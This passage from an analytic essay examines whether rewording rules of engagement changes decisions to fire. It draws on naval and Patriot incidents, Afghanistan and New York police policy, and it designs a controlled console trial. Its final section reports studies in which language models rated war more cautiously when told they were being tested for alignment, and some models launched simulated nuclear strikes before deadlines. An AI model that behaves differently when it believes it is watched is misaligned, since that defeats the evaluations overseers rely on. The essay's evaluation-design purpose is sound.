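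Officers can fairly reply that technical terms are often more precise than ordinary ones. In US artillery doctrine, to "neutralize" a target has meant putting it out of action temporarily, with losses of about 10 per cent as a rule of thumb, while to "destroy" it means losses of about 30 per cent. Replacing both terms with "kill" would make the order blunter but less clear. This defence doesn't apply when a spokesman says troops "neutralized" a man they had shot dead.

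The military can also argue that unemotional terms steady people under stress. That is plausible, but the experiments on euphemism did not test it. An operator might be calmer because she can concentrate on the radar picture, or because she has stopped thinking about the passengers. The table uses the signal detection model to show why the difference matters. It starts with an operator who fires at 90 per cent certainty when half the contacts are hostile. The sizes of the two changes are invented.

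| Effect of the neutral term | Non-hostile contacts engaged | Hostile contacts engaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.8% | 46% |
| She fires more readily, at 80% certainty | 4.5% | 62% |
| She tells contacts apart better (d rises from 2 to 2.2) | 1.8% | 54% |

An operator may engage more hostile contacts because she is calmer or because she needs less evidence before firing. A navy that counted only successful intercepts could mistake the second for the first, so it would also have to count false engagements. Until that is done, a drafter can keep "engage" for its precision and describe the danger in plain words beside it, for example: "Before you engage, check for signs that the contact is an airliner with passengers aboard."

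## What happened when real rules were reworded

Experiments haven't settled whether a sentence about passengers would make an operator slower to fire, but armed forces and police departments have often rewritten real rules. The simplest way to study the effect is to compare what people did before and after the change. Any difference may not be due to the wording, because new training and supervision can also change behavior. So can the disaster that usually prompts the rewrite, since it frightens crews and ends careers.

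### Two ships in the Persian Gulf

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 of its crew. The Stark never fired a weapon. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the official investigation. According to a heavily redacted copy of his report (Department of the Navy, 2018), the watch assumed that the aircraft would fly past and had organized themselves to collect data for a routine report on it.

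The ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, partly blamed the rules. He said they counted Iraqi aircraft as friendly and let him fire only on aircraft that showed hostility, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. Sharp disagreed. The U.S. Naval Institute's 1988 article *Stark Report* quotes his finding that the rules allowed the ship to defend itself "without absorbing the first hit".

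A comparison in the same article supports Sharp. Three days before the attack, an Iraqi fighter approached the destroyer USS Coontz, whose crew presumably had the same rules. They asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The Stark's crew did much less, and did it later. The article attributes this to the difference between having authority to act and expecting to need it. Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day, and the crews of American radar planes called them "strike support general" instead of "hostile". That label may have encouraged the Stark's watch to relax, but months of harmless flights would have done so too.

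After the attack, commanders changed the emphasis of the rules before the text. The Press' *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987) reported that the new message to American ships was "defend yourselves", although Admiral Harold Bernsen, who commanded them, said the rules of engagement had not changed. Revised rules followed, which Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, summarized in an endorsement to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He wrote that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at and had an "unambiguous responsibility to protect their units and people".

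Crowe wrote that the revision clarified the commanders' authority. If he and Sharp were both right, a captain could have fired first under either text, and the new one mainly stressed that defending the ship was a duty. The revision would then be unusually close to a framing change in a real order. But outsiders can't compare the two texts, because the public copy of the investigation omits all of the rules except the captain's primary responsibility, which is to defend his ship from attack or the threat of imminent attack.

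On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that Iran's air force also used. A crewman linked the flight to a transponder signal that probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, and the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Another crewman reported that it was descending toward the ship, although the ship's recordings show it climbing throughout. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire after he learned of the aircraft.

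Some of the evidence suggests that the Navy lowered the threshold for firing after a missed engagement, and that this led to a false one. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, listed the Stark among 16 considerations behind Rogers's decision. Crowe wrote that without the F-14 report, the crew would still have labelled the contact "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it in the same way. Like "weapons free", that label favours firing when a contact's identity is in doubt. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the area every week.

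Other evidence doesn't fit this explanation. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles, and his air-warfare adviser urged him to, but he waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away. A day earlier, the crew of USS Halsey had warned off an Iranian F-14 without shooting it down, presumably under the same rules. The admirals and generals who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted it was. If Crist was right, a more cautious rule might not have saved the airliner, because Rogers believed the aircraft was attacking.

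Much besides the rules had changed since the attack on the Stark. The Navy had reprimanded Brindel and his weapons officer, and the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that both would leave the service, so every captain in the Gulf knew that firing too late could end his career. American and Iranian forces had fought a battle in April 1988. Iran had moved F-14s to the airport, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the Fourth of July.

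A separate rule about helping merchant ships may also have influenced the outcome by bringing the cruiser into a battle, regardless of its captain's orders about aircraft. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported in April that American ships could now help some neutral vessels under Iranian attack. The gunfight on 3 July began after another American warship saw Iranian boats approaching a Pakistani merchant ship.

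Even without these complications, one shootdown is weak evidence about a rule. Suppose that under the old text there was a 5 per cent chance that an American ship would shoot down an airliner within a year, and that someone thought the new text was equally likely to have doubled this risk or left it unchanged. After the shootdown, they should raise their probability of a doubling only from 50 to 67 per cent, even assuming that nothing but the text had changed.

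Fogarty concluded that Rogers had followed the rules of engagement, and recommended leaving them as they were. He did want to reword the radio warnings that ships sent to aircraft, which he found ambiguous because a pilot couldn't tell which aircraft the ship was calling. His version gave the aircraft's transponder code, position, altitude, course and speed before warning it to turn away. Crist rejected this draft because the Navy had already issued a revised warning that he considered adequate. Fogarty thought the Iranian pilots were probably not listening to the frequency used for the warnings, in which case neither version would have helped.

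### Patriot and the rules inside the software

In Iraq in 2003, the most important wording was partly in software. American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the batteries apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that 18 per cent of Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft, which matches two out of 11.

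Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties during the invasion, so the risk to any one flight was tiny. But there were so few Iraqi missiles to shoot at that two mistakes made up nearly a fifth of the engagements. Similarly, false tags outnumbered correct ones on the patrol with few hostile contacts.

In 2004, the British board of inquiry into the Tornado reported that the battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to respond and fired in self-defence. The board criticized the classification criteria because they described anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the threat in Iraq. It also found that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft.

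The crew's orders let them fire at a missile attacking them, but the software's criteria determined what counted as an attacking missile. Rewriting the orders would not have protected the Tornado unless somebody had also changed those criteria or required the crew to check the software's classification.

The F/A-18 case is a clearer example of an order whose effect depended on the machine's settings. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts that Patriot crews kept their launchers in standby after the first loss, so that the system couldn't fire. When a battery's screen showed what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, a commander ordered the launchers to "ready". The commander meant them to prepare to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired without waiting for a further decision. There was no ballistic missile, and the battery hit an F/A-18.

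The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined both losses. SpaceNews reports that the panel concluded Patriot had too much autonomy and crews should have played a greater role in choosing targets. The panel also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot's radar picture with data from other sensors. Others had already noticed the identification problem, and Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel's remark that it was "not exactly a surprise".

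Training is another rival explanation. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills for keeping track of other aircraft had atrophied. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that people were "in the loop" for both shootdowns but did not understand how the system was working. More cautious wording on their cards would have required skills they had partly lost.

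Comparing two services with similar technology can help separate the effects of doctrine from those of equipment. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, the radar and weapon system on the Vincennes. Broadly, the Army taught crews to rely on Patriot's automatic operation, while the Navy kept more of the decision with the people on the ship. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which produced the study, concludes that an organization can build automation bias into its doctrine, training and certification, even when another uses the same kind of technology differently.

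This is plausible, but the comparison covers only two services, which differ in more than doctrine. Patriot crews prepared for ballistic missiles, which arrive so fast that a person has little time to contribute. Those crews were also small, while an Aegis ship has a room full of specialists. Aegis crews could make the same kind of mistake, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon planned to modify the displays and test operators psychologically. If Aegis crews made fewer errors in later years, those changes could have contributed as much as the Navy's written doctrine.

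### Afghanistan after July 2009

The war in Afghanistan involved far more decisions to count. In July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, the NATO commander there, issued a tactical directive that told leaders to "scrutinize and limit the use of force like close air support" against homes and other places where civilians were likely to die. Troops could still defend themselves when they had no other option. The directive tightened his predecessor's policy on reducing civilian harm and explained it differently. McChrystal argued that killing civilians would turn Afghans against NATO and lose the war.

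The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. These deaths fell by 47 per cent in two years while the fighting grew much heavier. Total civilian deaths rose from 2,118 to 2,777 over the same period because insurgents killed more people.

The directive probably contributed, since deaths fell most clearly in air attacks, which were its main subject. But the older guidance was still in force for six months of 2009, so the new text can't have affected deaths in those months. NATO had also begun to track and investigate civilian casualties more systematically. McChrystal took command shortly before he signed the directive, and officers knew that he cared about civilian casualties, so they might have called in fewer air strikes even if he had only given a speech.

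Critics argued that the restrictions endangered troops, but national death totals can't show whether they did. American military deaths rose from about 155 in 2008 to about 500 in 2010, which seems to support the critics. But the number of American troops also roughly tripled, and many of the deaths came from roadside bombs, which air support often can't prevent. Testing the claim would require comparing similar firefights in which commanders did and did not have air support available.

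When General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in 2010, he kept the main restrictions but forbade subordinate commanders to add their own without his approval. He evidently thought some units had made the rules stricter as they passed them down. Soldiers in those units may have been following restrictions that McChrystal never wrote, in which case even a perfect measurement of their behaviour wouldn't show the effect of his wording.

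### New York, 1972

Police departments have better data because officers fire their guns often enough for researchers to count the shootings. Officers use pistols and have no software to propose targets, but like operators of autonomous weapons, they may have to decide within seconds, in fear of their lives, and defend the decision later.

In August 1972, New York's police department issued an order called T.O.P. 237. State law already allowed officers to shoot only in defence of life or to arrest people for certain violent felonies. The order also required them to use the minimum force and to try "every other reasonable means" before firing. It banned warning shots, and banned shooting at or from a moving vehicle unless its occupants were using deadly force by some means other than the vehicle.

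The same order created a board of senior officials to review every shot an officer fired. The board could question officers and witnesses. By August 1976 it had ruled on 2,155 shootings and found 71 per cent of them within the law and the guidelines. It recommended retraining in 18 per cent, discipline in 8 per cent and criminal charges in 1 per cent.

*Administrative Interventions Upon Police Shooting Discretion* (Fyfe, 1978) compared the 85 weeks before the order with the 176 weeks after it. The average number of officers who reported firing fell 30 per cent, from 18.4 a week to 12.9. Much of that fall came from a drop in warning shots. The table leaves out officers who fired only warning shots, and its weekly averages come from the totals in Fyfe's paper.

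| Reason the officer gave | Officers per week before | Officers per week after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence of life | 10.6 | 8.7 | −18% |
| Preventing or ending a crime | 2.0 | 0.5 | −74% |
| Both of these together | 12.6 | 9.3 | −27% |
| Accident | 0.7 | 1.1 | +74% |

The order restricted shots at fleeing suspects much more than shots in defence of life, so comparing the first two rows gives a rough idea of how much the new policy mattered. In percentage terms, shooting to stop a crime fell four times as much as shooting in defence of life. If a calmer city had caused the whole fall, both should have fallen by about the same percentage.

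That comparison depends on officers reporting their reasons honestly, and some apparently didn't. After the ban on warning shots, Fyfe noticed a surge in reports from officers who said they had "tripped on curbs" while chasing somebody and accidentally fired into the air. The board usually sent officers to a class for an accident but recommended discipline for a warning shot. Officers had a similar reason to describe a shot at a fleeing burglar as self-defence.

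The third row is more reliable because moving a shot from one of the first two categories to the other doesn't change their total. Even if every additional accident was really a deliberate shot at somebody, the total would still have fallen by about 23 per cent. Some officers may also have stopped reporting shots that missed, although Fyfe thought this would be hard to hide in a crowded city where police rarely worked alone.

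The fall had also begun before the order. The number of officers firing peaked at 210 in May and June 1972 and dropped to 175 in July and August, but the order only took effect on 18 August. Departments tend to tighten their rules when shootings are unusually frequent, and an unusually bad period is often followed by a better one with or without a new rule. But shootings stayed below the earlier peak for the next three years, which a brief return to normal wouldn't explain by itself.

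Crime doesn't explain it well either. Reported homicides fell only slightly, from 1,691 in 1972 to 1,645 in 1975, and arrests for violent felonies rose from about 33,000 to 39,000. But the Black Liberation Army, a radical group, had made most of its attempts to assassinate police officers before the order. Fewer ambushes could explain some of the fall in defensive shooting and in injuries to officers, which dropped from 4.4 a week to 2.5.

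The injury figures still matter because opponents had warned that the policy would endanger the police. The Police Executive Research Forum (2020) describes strong objections from the police union. If the policy put officers at greater risk, some other change more than offset that risk.

Of all these cases, New York comes closest to showing that particular words matter. The rule "The firing of a warning shot is prohibited" left officers nothing to interpret, and reports of officers firing only warning shots fell by 82 per cent, from 3.6 a week to 0.6. Defensive shooting fell by only 18 per cent under the phrase "every other reasonable means", which is much more open to interpretation. A drafter might conclude that specific prohibitions work better than open wording.

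That may well be right, but officers could also give up warning shots more easily because they needed them less than shots in self-defence. The board could also punish a warning shot without having to decide whether it was reasonable. Clear wording might therefore have worked mainly by making enforcement easier. If so, rewording an operator's card may have less effect where no board reviews decisions.

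A second order, in August 1973, mostly clarified the first. Shootings fell again for about six months, but the wording may not have been the cause, because the order also changed enforcement by creating local review boards, and shootings tend to decline in winter anyway. The order's one new restriction allowed officers to fire at animals only when nothing else would work. Reports of shots at animals nevertheless nearly doubled over the whole period after the first order, perhaps because officers had become more careful to report them.

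The long-term fall in shots fired is also too large to attribute to the wording alone. According to the IACP, an association of police chiefs, New York's officers fired 2,510 shots in 1972 and an average of 343 a year from 2008 to 2010, a fall of 86 per cent. An order from 1972 may have started that decline, but crime and training also changed over those decades.

### Comparing one place with another

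A before-and-after comparison is more convincing when some places receive the new rule and others don't. The US Supreme Court created a similar situation in 1985 with *Tennessee v. Garner*. Many states had let police shoot any fleeing person they suspected of a felony. The court ruled that officers could shoot only if they had good reason to believe the suspect threatened death or serious injury. Some states had to abandon their old rule, while others already had laws that met the new standard.

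In *The Influence of the Garner Decision on Police Use of Deadly Force* (1994), Abraham Tennenbaum estimated that killings by police fell by about 16 per cent after the ruling. They fell more in the states whose laws the court had invalidated, as one would expect if the rule itself mattered. But they also fell in states whose laws already complied. Publicity about the case may have made officers there more careful, or departments may have tightened their own policies at the same time. Police killings may also have been declining for unrelated reasons, in which case only the extra fall in the first group of states can be attributed to the ruling.

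Departments under similar laws can also have very different policies. Fyfe (1988), in *Police Shooting*, found in data from ten large jurisdictions that differences in their surroundings did not explain why some had much higher rates of police shootings, and that the departments' philosophies and policies seemed to play a significant role. Earlier differences in police shootings between New York and Philadelphia came largely from cases in which the officer apparently had a choice, which are the kind a rule is most likely to prevent.

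A chief who writes a strict policy probably also hires, trains and disciplines officers differently, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the wording either. But they weaken the argument that rules are useless because shootings only reflect how dangerous a city is. Together with New York's figures, they are fairly good evidence that a stricter rule reduces shooting when somebody reviews each shot and acts on the result.

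None of these organizations rephrased a rule while keeping its meaning, the training and the enforcement the same. Bernsen's "defend yourselves" may have come closest, because he insisted that the rules had not changed, but his ships were on heightened alert and 37 sailors had just died. There seems to be no public count of how often his crews challenged aircraft, locked radars onto them or asked permission to fire in the weeks before and after he said it.

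## How the effects could be tested

An experimenter can give two groups the same training, equipment and supervision and change only one sentence of the rules, which no navy or police department has done. A questionnaire can compare many wordings cheaply but puts nobody under pressure, while an exercise at sea is realistic but expensive and can compare two at most. A sensible programme would start with cheap studies of many wordings, then test only a few of them at a console or on a ship.

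### Four stages

| Stage | What it adds | Main cost or weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews | How operators and lawyers read each text | No decisions to measure |
| Written vignettes | Choices under several wordings | Unlimited time and no consequences |
| Console simulation | A time limit, a radar picture and machine advice | About an hour each from some 200 operators |
| Unit exercise | Whole crews, commanders and real staff work | Ships or batteries, and too few crews for precision |

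In the interviews, researchers would give operators and military lawyers a draft rule and ask for the lowest probability at which it permits firing. They would then describe ten contacts and ask whether the rule permits, requires or forbids an attack on each. This would test the first answer, because somebody who says "95 per cent" may still allow an attack on a contact that he rates at 80. If the lawyers mean the threshold to be 95 per cent and the operators read it as 80, the headquarters can fix the text before further testing. Forty readers would be enough for a first look, since the margin of error on their average answer would be about 5 points if the standard deviation were 15 points.

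In a vignette study, participants read about a situation and decide what to do. Roblyer's online survey of officers suggests that researchers could realistically compare a handful of wordings this way. But participants can take as long as they like, so an effect that depends on haste may not appear. If a headquarters plans to use a wording, researchers should therefore also test it at a console under time pressure, even if it made no difference in the vignettes.

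A console simulation is the most realistic stage at which researchers still control everything the operator sees. They have less control in a unit exercise, where a staff turns the order into cards and briefings. The exercise therefore tests whether a difference in headquarters' wording still reaches the operator at the console.

Researchers would have to randomize whole crews, since people on the same watch talk to each other. With ten crews on each card, 20 hostile contacts per crew, and moderately similar decisions within each crew, the exercise could reliably detect only a difference of about 30 percentage points in the share of hostile contacts engaged. In the signal detection model, even reading a phrase as 90 per cent certainty instead of 70 changes that share by only 26 points, so the exercise could miss the effect. The exercise is more useful for finding problems that a console would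 never show, such as a commander who adds a restriction of his own.

### A console trial in full

Each operator sits alone at a simulated air-defence console and judges 40 contacts, half of them hostile. The battery queues every unidentified contact in range for engagement and tags it "hostile" or "not hostile". The tags are right for 16 of the 20 hostile contacts and 16 of the 20 harmless ones, and operators know these rates from the start. The tags are therefore worth using, unlike the labels in the Australian cadet experiments, which were right only half the time.

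The operator's card has one of two certainty phrases and one of two role sentences:

- "Engage only if you have reasonable certainty that the contact is hostile", or "Engage only if you are at least 90% sure that the contact is hostile".
- "Approve the queued engagements that meet this rule", or "Veto the queued engagements that do not meet this rule".

A computer randomly gives each operator one of four cards. Every operator sees both correct and wrong tags, so researchers can compare how the same person handles each.

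The role sentence is harder to test fairly, because real approval and veto systems do different things when the operator does nothing. In this trial, the console has a "fire" key and a "hold" key whichever card the operator is given, and she has 15 seconds to press one. If she presses neither, the contact passes to another ship, so doing nothing neither approves nor vetoes anything. Both role sentences therefore accurately describe the same equipment. Researchers would still count the contacts she lets pass, since a card that produces more of them has made her slower or less sure of her job.

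The operator can also open the contact's track history, a transponder check and a radio call, each of which takes two seconds. Before the test, everyone practises on the same ten contacts without learning which answers were right. Feedback would teach operators a threshold, and the card's wording might then stop affecting their decisions. Real crews get feedback in drills, so this trial would probably exaggerate the effect of wording on a well-drilled crew. A follow-up could add feedback and measure how quickly the effect fades.

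### What to measure

The main outcome is the share of hostile contacts that operators engage. Researchers would also record false engagements, response time, what information operators open, and how often they override a wrong tag. If operators respond more slowly and open more information with one card than with another, that would suggest the card makes them check more carefully.

None of these measures alone can show whether a wording made operators more cautious or just worse at the task. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the share of hostile contacts engaged and F the share of harmless ones, and let z(H) be the point on a standard bell curve below which a share H of the curve lies. Then:

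d = z(H) − z(F) and x* = −z(F)

As in the earlier model, d measures how well operators tell contacts apart and x* is their cut-off. When half the contacts are hostile, the operators' behaviour implies a certainty p, where ln(p/(1 − p)) = d·x* − d²/2. Three invented groups illustrate the calculation.

| Group | Hostile engaged | Harmless engaged | d | x* | Implied certainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
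| A | 60% | 4.0% | 2.0 | 1.75 | 82% |
| B | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| C | 50% | 4.0% | 1.75 | 1.75 | 82% |

Groups B and C both engage hostile contacts at a rate 10 percentage points lower than group A. Group B requires more certainty before it fires. Group C requires no more certainty than group A but is worse at telling hostile contacts from others, perhaps because its card takes longer to read. A headquarters might welcome group B's wording but should reject group C's.

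With about six measures and two wordings, a researcher could run 12 tests. If neither wording had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level would still be 46 per cent. Researchers should therefore publicly register the main outcome before they start and treat results on the other outcomes as tentative evidence.

### Why the trial needs a comprehension check

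Operators told to be "at least 90% sure" might fire less often than those told to have "reasonable certainty". This could be a framing effect, or many in the second group may have read "reasonable certainty" as 80 per cent and followed that rule. To tell which, researchers need to know what each operator took the phrase to mean.

Operators who are asked after the test what percentage "reasonable certainty" means may adjust their answer to fit what they did, and asking just before the test would suggest a number to those whose card has none. It would be better to ask everyone during the interviews, a few weeks earlier, before the computer assigns any cards. Researchers can then compare only the operators who read the phrase as about 90 per cent. For these operators the two cards state the same rule, and each received one at random. If those with different cards still fire at different rates,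 the wording is the likely cause, provided their readings have not changed since the interviews.

This wastes most of the sample if few operators give that answer. Researchers could instead print personal cards, so that the two wordings are equivalent for each participant. An operator who reads "reasonable certainty" as 80 per cent would get either that phrase or "at least 80% sure". This would help a psychologist studying framing, but no navy will issue a different number to each operator. A drafter who has to choose between two cards needs a direct comparison of those cards, whatever the reason for any difference in operators' decisions.

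After the session, researchers should separately check how operators understood the role sentence by asking what happens to a contact if the operator presses neither key. Some people with the veto card will probably answer that the battery fires. They believed they were operating a different machine, so their results are little evidence of how people react to two descriptions of the same one.

### How many operators

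Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in the share of hostile contacts engaged from 60 to 50 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one of this size, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. If every decision were independent, the number needed in each group would be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

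The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. But decisions by the same person are not independent, because a cautious operator is cautious about most contacts. If each person judges m hostile contacts and the correlation between that person's decisions is r, the number of decisions needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 contacts and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 4.8, so each group needs 385 × 4.8 = 1,848 decisions, or about 93 people.

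| Hostile contacts per person | People per group, r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 93 | 139 | 201 |
| 20 | 38 | 93 | 166 |
| 100 | 23 | 81 | 157 |

Longer sessions therefore help much less than one might expect. At a correlation of 0.2, increasing the number of hostile contacts from 20 to 100 reduces the number of participants needed by only 12 per group, and the longer sessions exhaust those who take part. The correlation matters more than session length but is unknown for this task, so a pilot should estimate it before the researchers decide how many participants to recruit.

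Researchers can test both wordings on the same 186 people, because each operator gets one certainty phrase and one role sentence. Testing whether one wording changes the effect of the other takes more people. To detect that the certainty phrase has an effect 10 points larger under "veto" than under "approve", researchers would need about four times as many, or roughly 740. They should probably not attempt this unless each wording's own effect turns out to be large.

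Each operator could also use both certainty phrases, in separate sessions. Differences in how cautious operators generally are would then cancel out. In theory, 16 people would be enough if the wording affected everyone equally. But an operator who had worked for an hour under "at least 90% sure" would still remember that number when her next card said "reasonable certainty". This design might work for the role sentences, but people would notice what had changed and could guess the purpose of the experiment.

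False engagements are harder to measure because they are rarer. In the example, groups A and B differ by less than 2 percentage points in the share of harmless contacts they engage. Detecting that difference directly would take about 370 people per group, four times the number planned. The trial could therefore show that a wording makes operators engage fewer hostile contacts without showing whether it protects airliners. It would also often fail to detect a difference between groups B and C.

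A partial remedy is to have operators rate, in a final block of contacts, how likely each one is to be hostile. Ratings give more information than yes-or-no answers, and collecting them last keeps them from affecting the main results. Including contacts that the software tags wrongly also helps, since operators are more likely to fire at a harmless contact when it is tagged as hostile. However, each operator sees only four such contacts, so a test with 100 operators per group would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 13 percentage points in how often they resist the tag.

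### Making "no effect" a finding

If the trial finds no significant difference, the wording may not matter, or the trial may have been too small. An equivalence test can distinguish between these possibilities. Before the trial, the researchers choose a margin, which is the largest difference they would ignore. Afterwards, they calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, they can report that any effect is probably too small to matter. This is equivalent to using two one-sided tests, each at the 5 per cent level, to rule out an effect beyond the margin in either direction.

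If the margin is 10 points and there is no true difference, the test needs about 99 people per group for 80 per cent power. A sample of 100 per group, or 200 in all, is enough for both this test and the ordinary one. The table shows how to interpret three possible results.

| Observed difference | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | −4 to 8 | −5 to 9 | Any effect is probably under 10 points |
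| 6 points | 0 to 12 | −1 to 13 | Undecided |
| 12 points | 6 to 18 | 5 to 19 | The wording matters |

An ordinary report would call both the 2-point and the 6-point results "not significant", but only the 2-point result gives a drafter any reason to treat the cards as interchangeable.

A navy that worries about shooting down airliners should not treat a 10-point margin as negligible. In the example, groups A and B differ by exactly 10 points in hostile contacts engaged, and group B makes little more than half as many false engagements as group A. A 5-point margin would be more defensible, but it requires about 395 people per group. A single service may not be able to spare that many air-defence operators, so allied navies would have to pool their results or accept the wider margin and acknowledge it in their report.

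### When a language model reads the rule too

In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the department was building a network of AI agents to give commanders better information faster, NDTV reported. Scale AI has described agents that would plan, test and carry out several steps in a row, but according to Just Security, it is unclear where such agents fall under the Pentagon's definitions. If an agent runs on a language model, its instructions could include the rules of engagement. When headquarters reworded a rule, the operator would then see the new text on her card, and the model would use the same text when advising her.

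Adding a single sentence to a prompt can greatly change a language model's answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The prompts forecast the chance of success, domestic support, civilian casualties, military casualties and cost, each as either low or high. Every model rated all 32 combinations ten times, with and without the opening sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". That sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and ratings fell for all 20 models, by between 5 and 27 points.

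The sentence also changed which facts most influenced the models' ratings, although it added no facts about the war. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models, but adding it made civilian casualties the largest influence on 12. This happened mainly because domestic support and the chance of success lost influence, and there was only weak evidence that civilian casualties gained any. A tester who recorded only the average rating would have concluded that the models were safer and missed this change.

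Vignettes for human operators could use the same design. By varying each contact's speed, height, course, transponder reply and tag, researchers could learn whether a rule's wording changes how much weight operators give a civilian transponder reply, even when it doesn't change how often they fire overall.

Deciding whether to start a war differs greatly from classifying a radar contact, and the study's added sentence concerned the test, not when to use force. But the study is still relevant to testing military advisers, because a model whose instructions mention a test may behave more cautiously than the same model in service. Testers should therefore give the model exactly the instructions it will have in the field. They also can't rely on asking the model whether a phrase influenced it. Chupilkin cites earlier research in which models' explanations left out cues that had affected their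 answers.

Describing outcomes as gains or losses seems to affect models much as it affects people. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that models in geopolitical scenarios usually took more risk when outcomes were described as losses, though the shift was smaller than in civilian scenarios. In the geopolitical scenarios, they chose to escalate only once in more than 700 valid decisions, so counting only escalations would have shown no effect of wording. A trial of an AI air-defence adviser therefore needs contacts for which the model sometimes recommends firing and sometimes doesn't.

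Both versions of a rule also have to be tested with the same time limit, because a different time limit could change operators' decisions regardless of the wording. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that in simulated nuclear crises the same model behaved in opposite ways under different time conditions, and that some models launched nuclear attacks before a deadline to avoid certain defeat.

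Some of the apparent effect of a new wording will be noise. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' decisions changed when a crisis prompt was reworded, but also when the same prompt was run again. Researchers should run each text many times and take seriously only differences larger than those between repeated runs. They should also test a paraphrase that nobody expects to matter. If "at least 90% sure" and "no less than 90% sure" produce different advice, a similar gap between either of them and "reasonable certainty" is weak evidence that the required level of certainty affects the advice.

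*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) shows how to vary only the language of a prompt and keep everything else constant. A language model reads a fixed history of nine rounds in an escalating crisis and makes only the tenth decision, so its own earlier choices can't explain any difference in that decision. An air-defence version would likewise fix the radar contact's track and vary only the wording of the rule.

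Testing the model alone takes few resources, but the trial also needs operators because they make the decisions. A rule's wording can affect an operator directly, when she reads it on her card, or indirectly, through the advice the model produces under that rule. To separate these effects, the trial needs two arms. In one, all operators see the same saved advice, whichever card they hold. In the other, each operator sees advice that the model produced under the rule on her own card. The figures below are invented.

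| Advice | Hostile contacts engaged, "reasonable certainty" | "At least 90% sure" | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same saved advice for everyone | 60% | 56% | 4 points |
| Advice produced under the operator's own rule | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

The direct effect of the words on the operator is the fall of 4 points, and the other 6 points come from the altered advice. Measuring those 6 points with any confidence would take about 2,000 operators, because researchers would again be comparing one difference with another.

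Researchers can get a rough estimate of the effect of altered advice for much less money. Suppose the rule change switches the model's recommendation from firing to holding fire on 15 of every 100 hostile contacts, and operators in the main trial fire 40 percentage points more often when advised to fire than when advised to hold fire. Altered advice should then lower the rate of firing by about 6 percentage points (15 per cent of 40). This estimate may be too low, since the changed recommendations will probably be on borderline contacts, where operators rely most on advice.

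The researchers would need to store every piece of advice along with the exact version of the model, because companies can alter a model without notice, as Chupilkin warns.

There is reason to be wary of using models in place of operators, even though models are cheap to run. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), models played the participants in existing studies. When the researchers paraphrased the instructions without changing the information, the models' scores moved by up to 13.3 percentage points. Those scores are on a different scale from a rate of firing, but models this sensitive to phrasing are a poor tool for measuring how sensitive real operators are to it.

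### Students, simulated deaths and secret rules

Researchers will often have to recruit students, since trained operators are scarce. A student's rate of firing is a poor guide to an officer's, but the trial measures the difference between two cards, and that difference might carry over even if the rates don't. This assumption is hard to check properly, because showing that a wording affects operators 10 points more than students would take about 740 people. It seems wiser to use students to set the difficulty of the contacts, estimate the correlation and find confusing instructions, and to save the operators for the trial itself. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* took a similar approach and tightened its controls after a pilot study.

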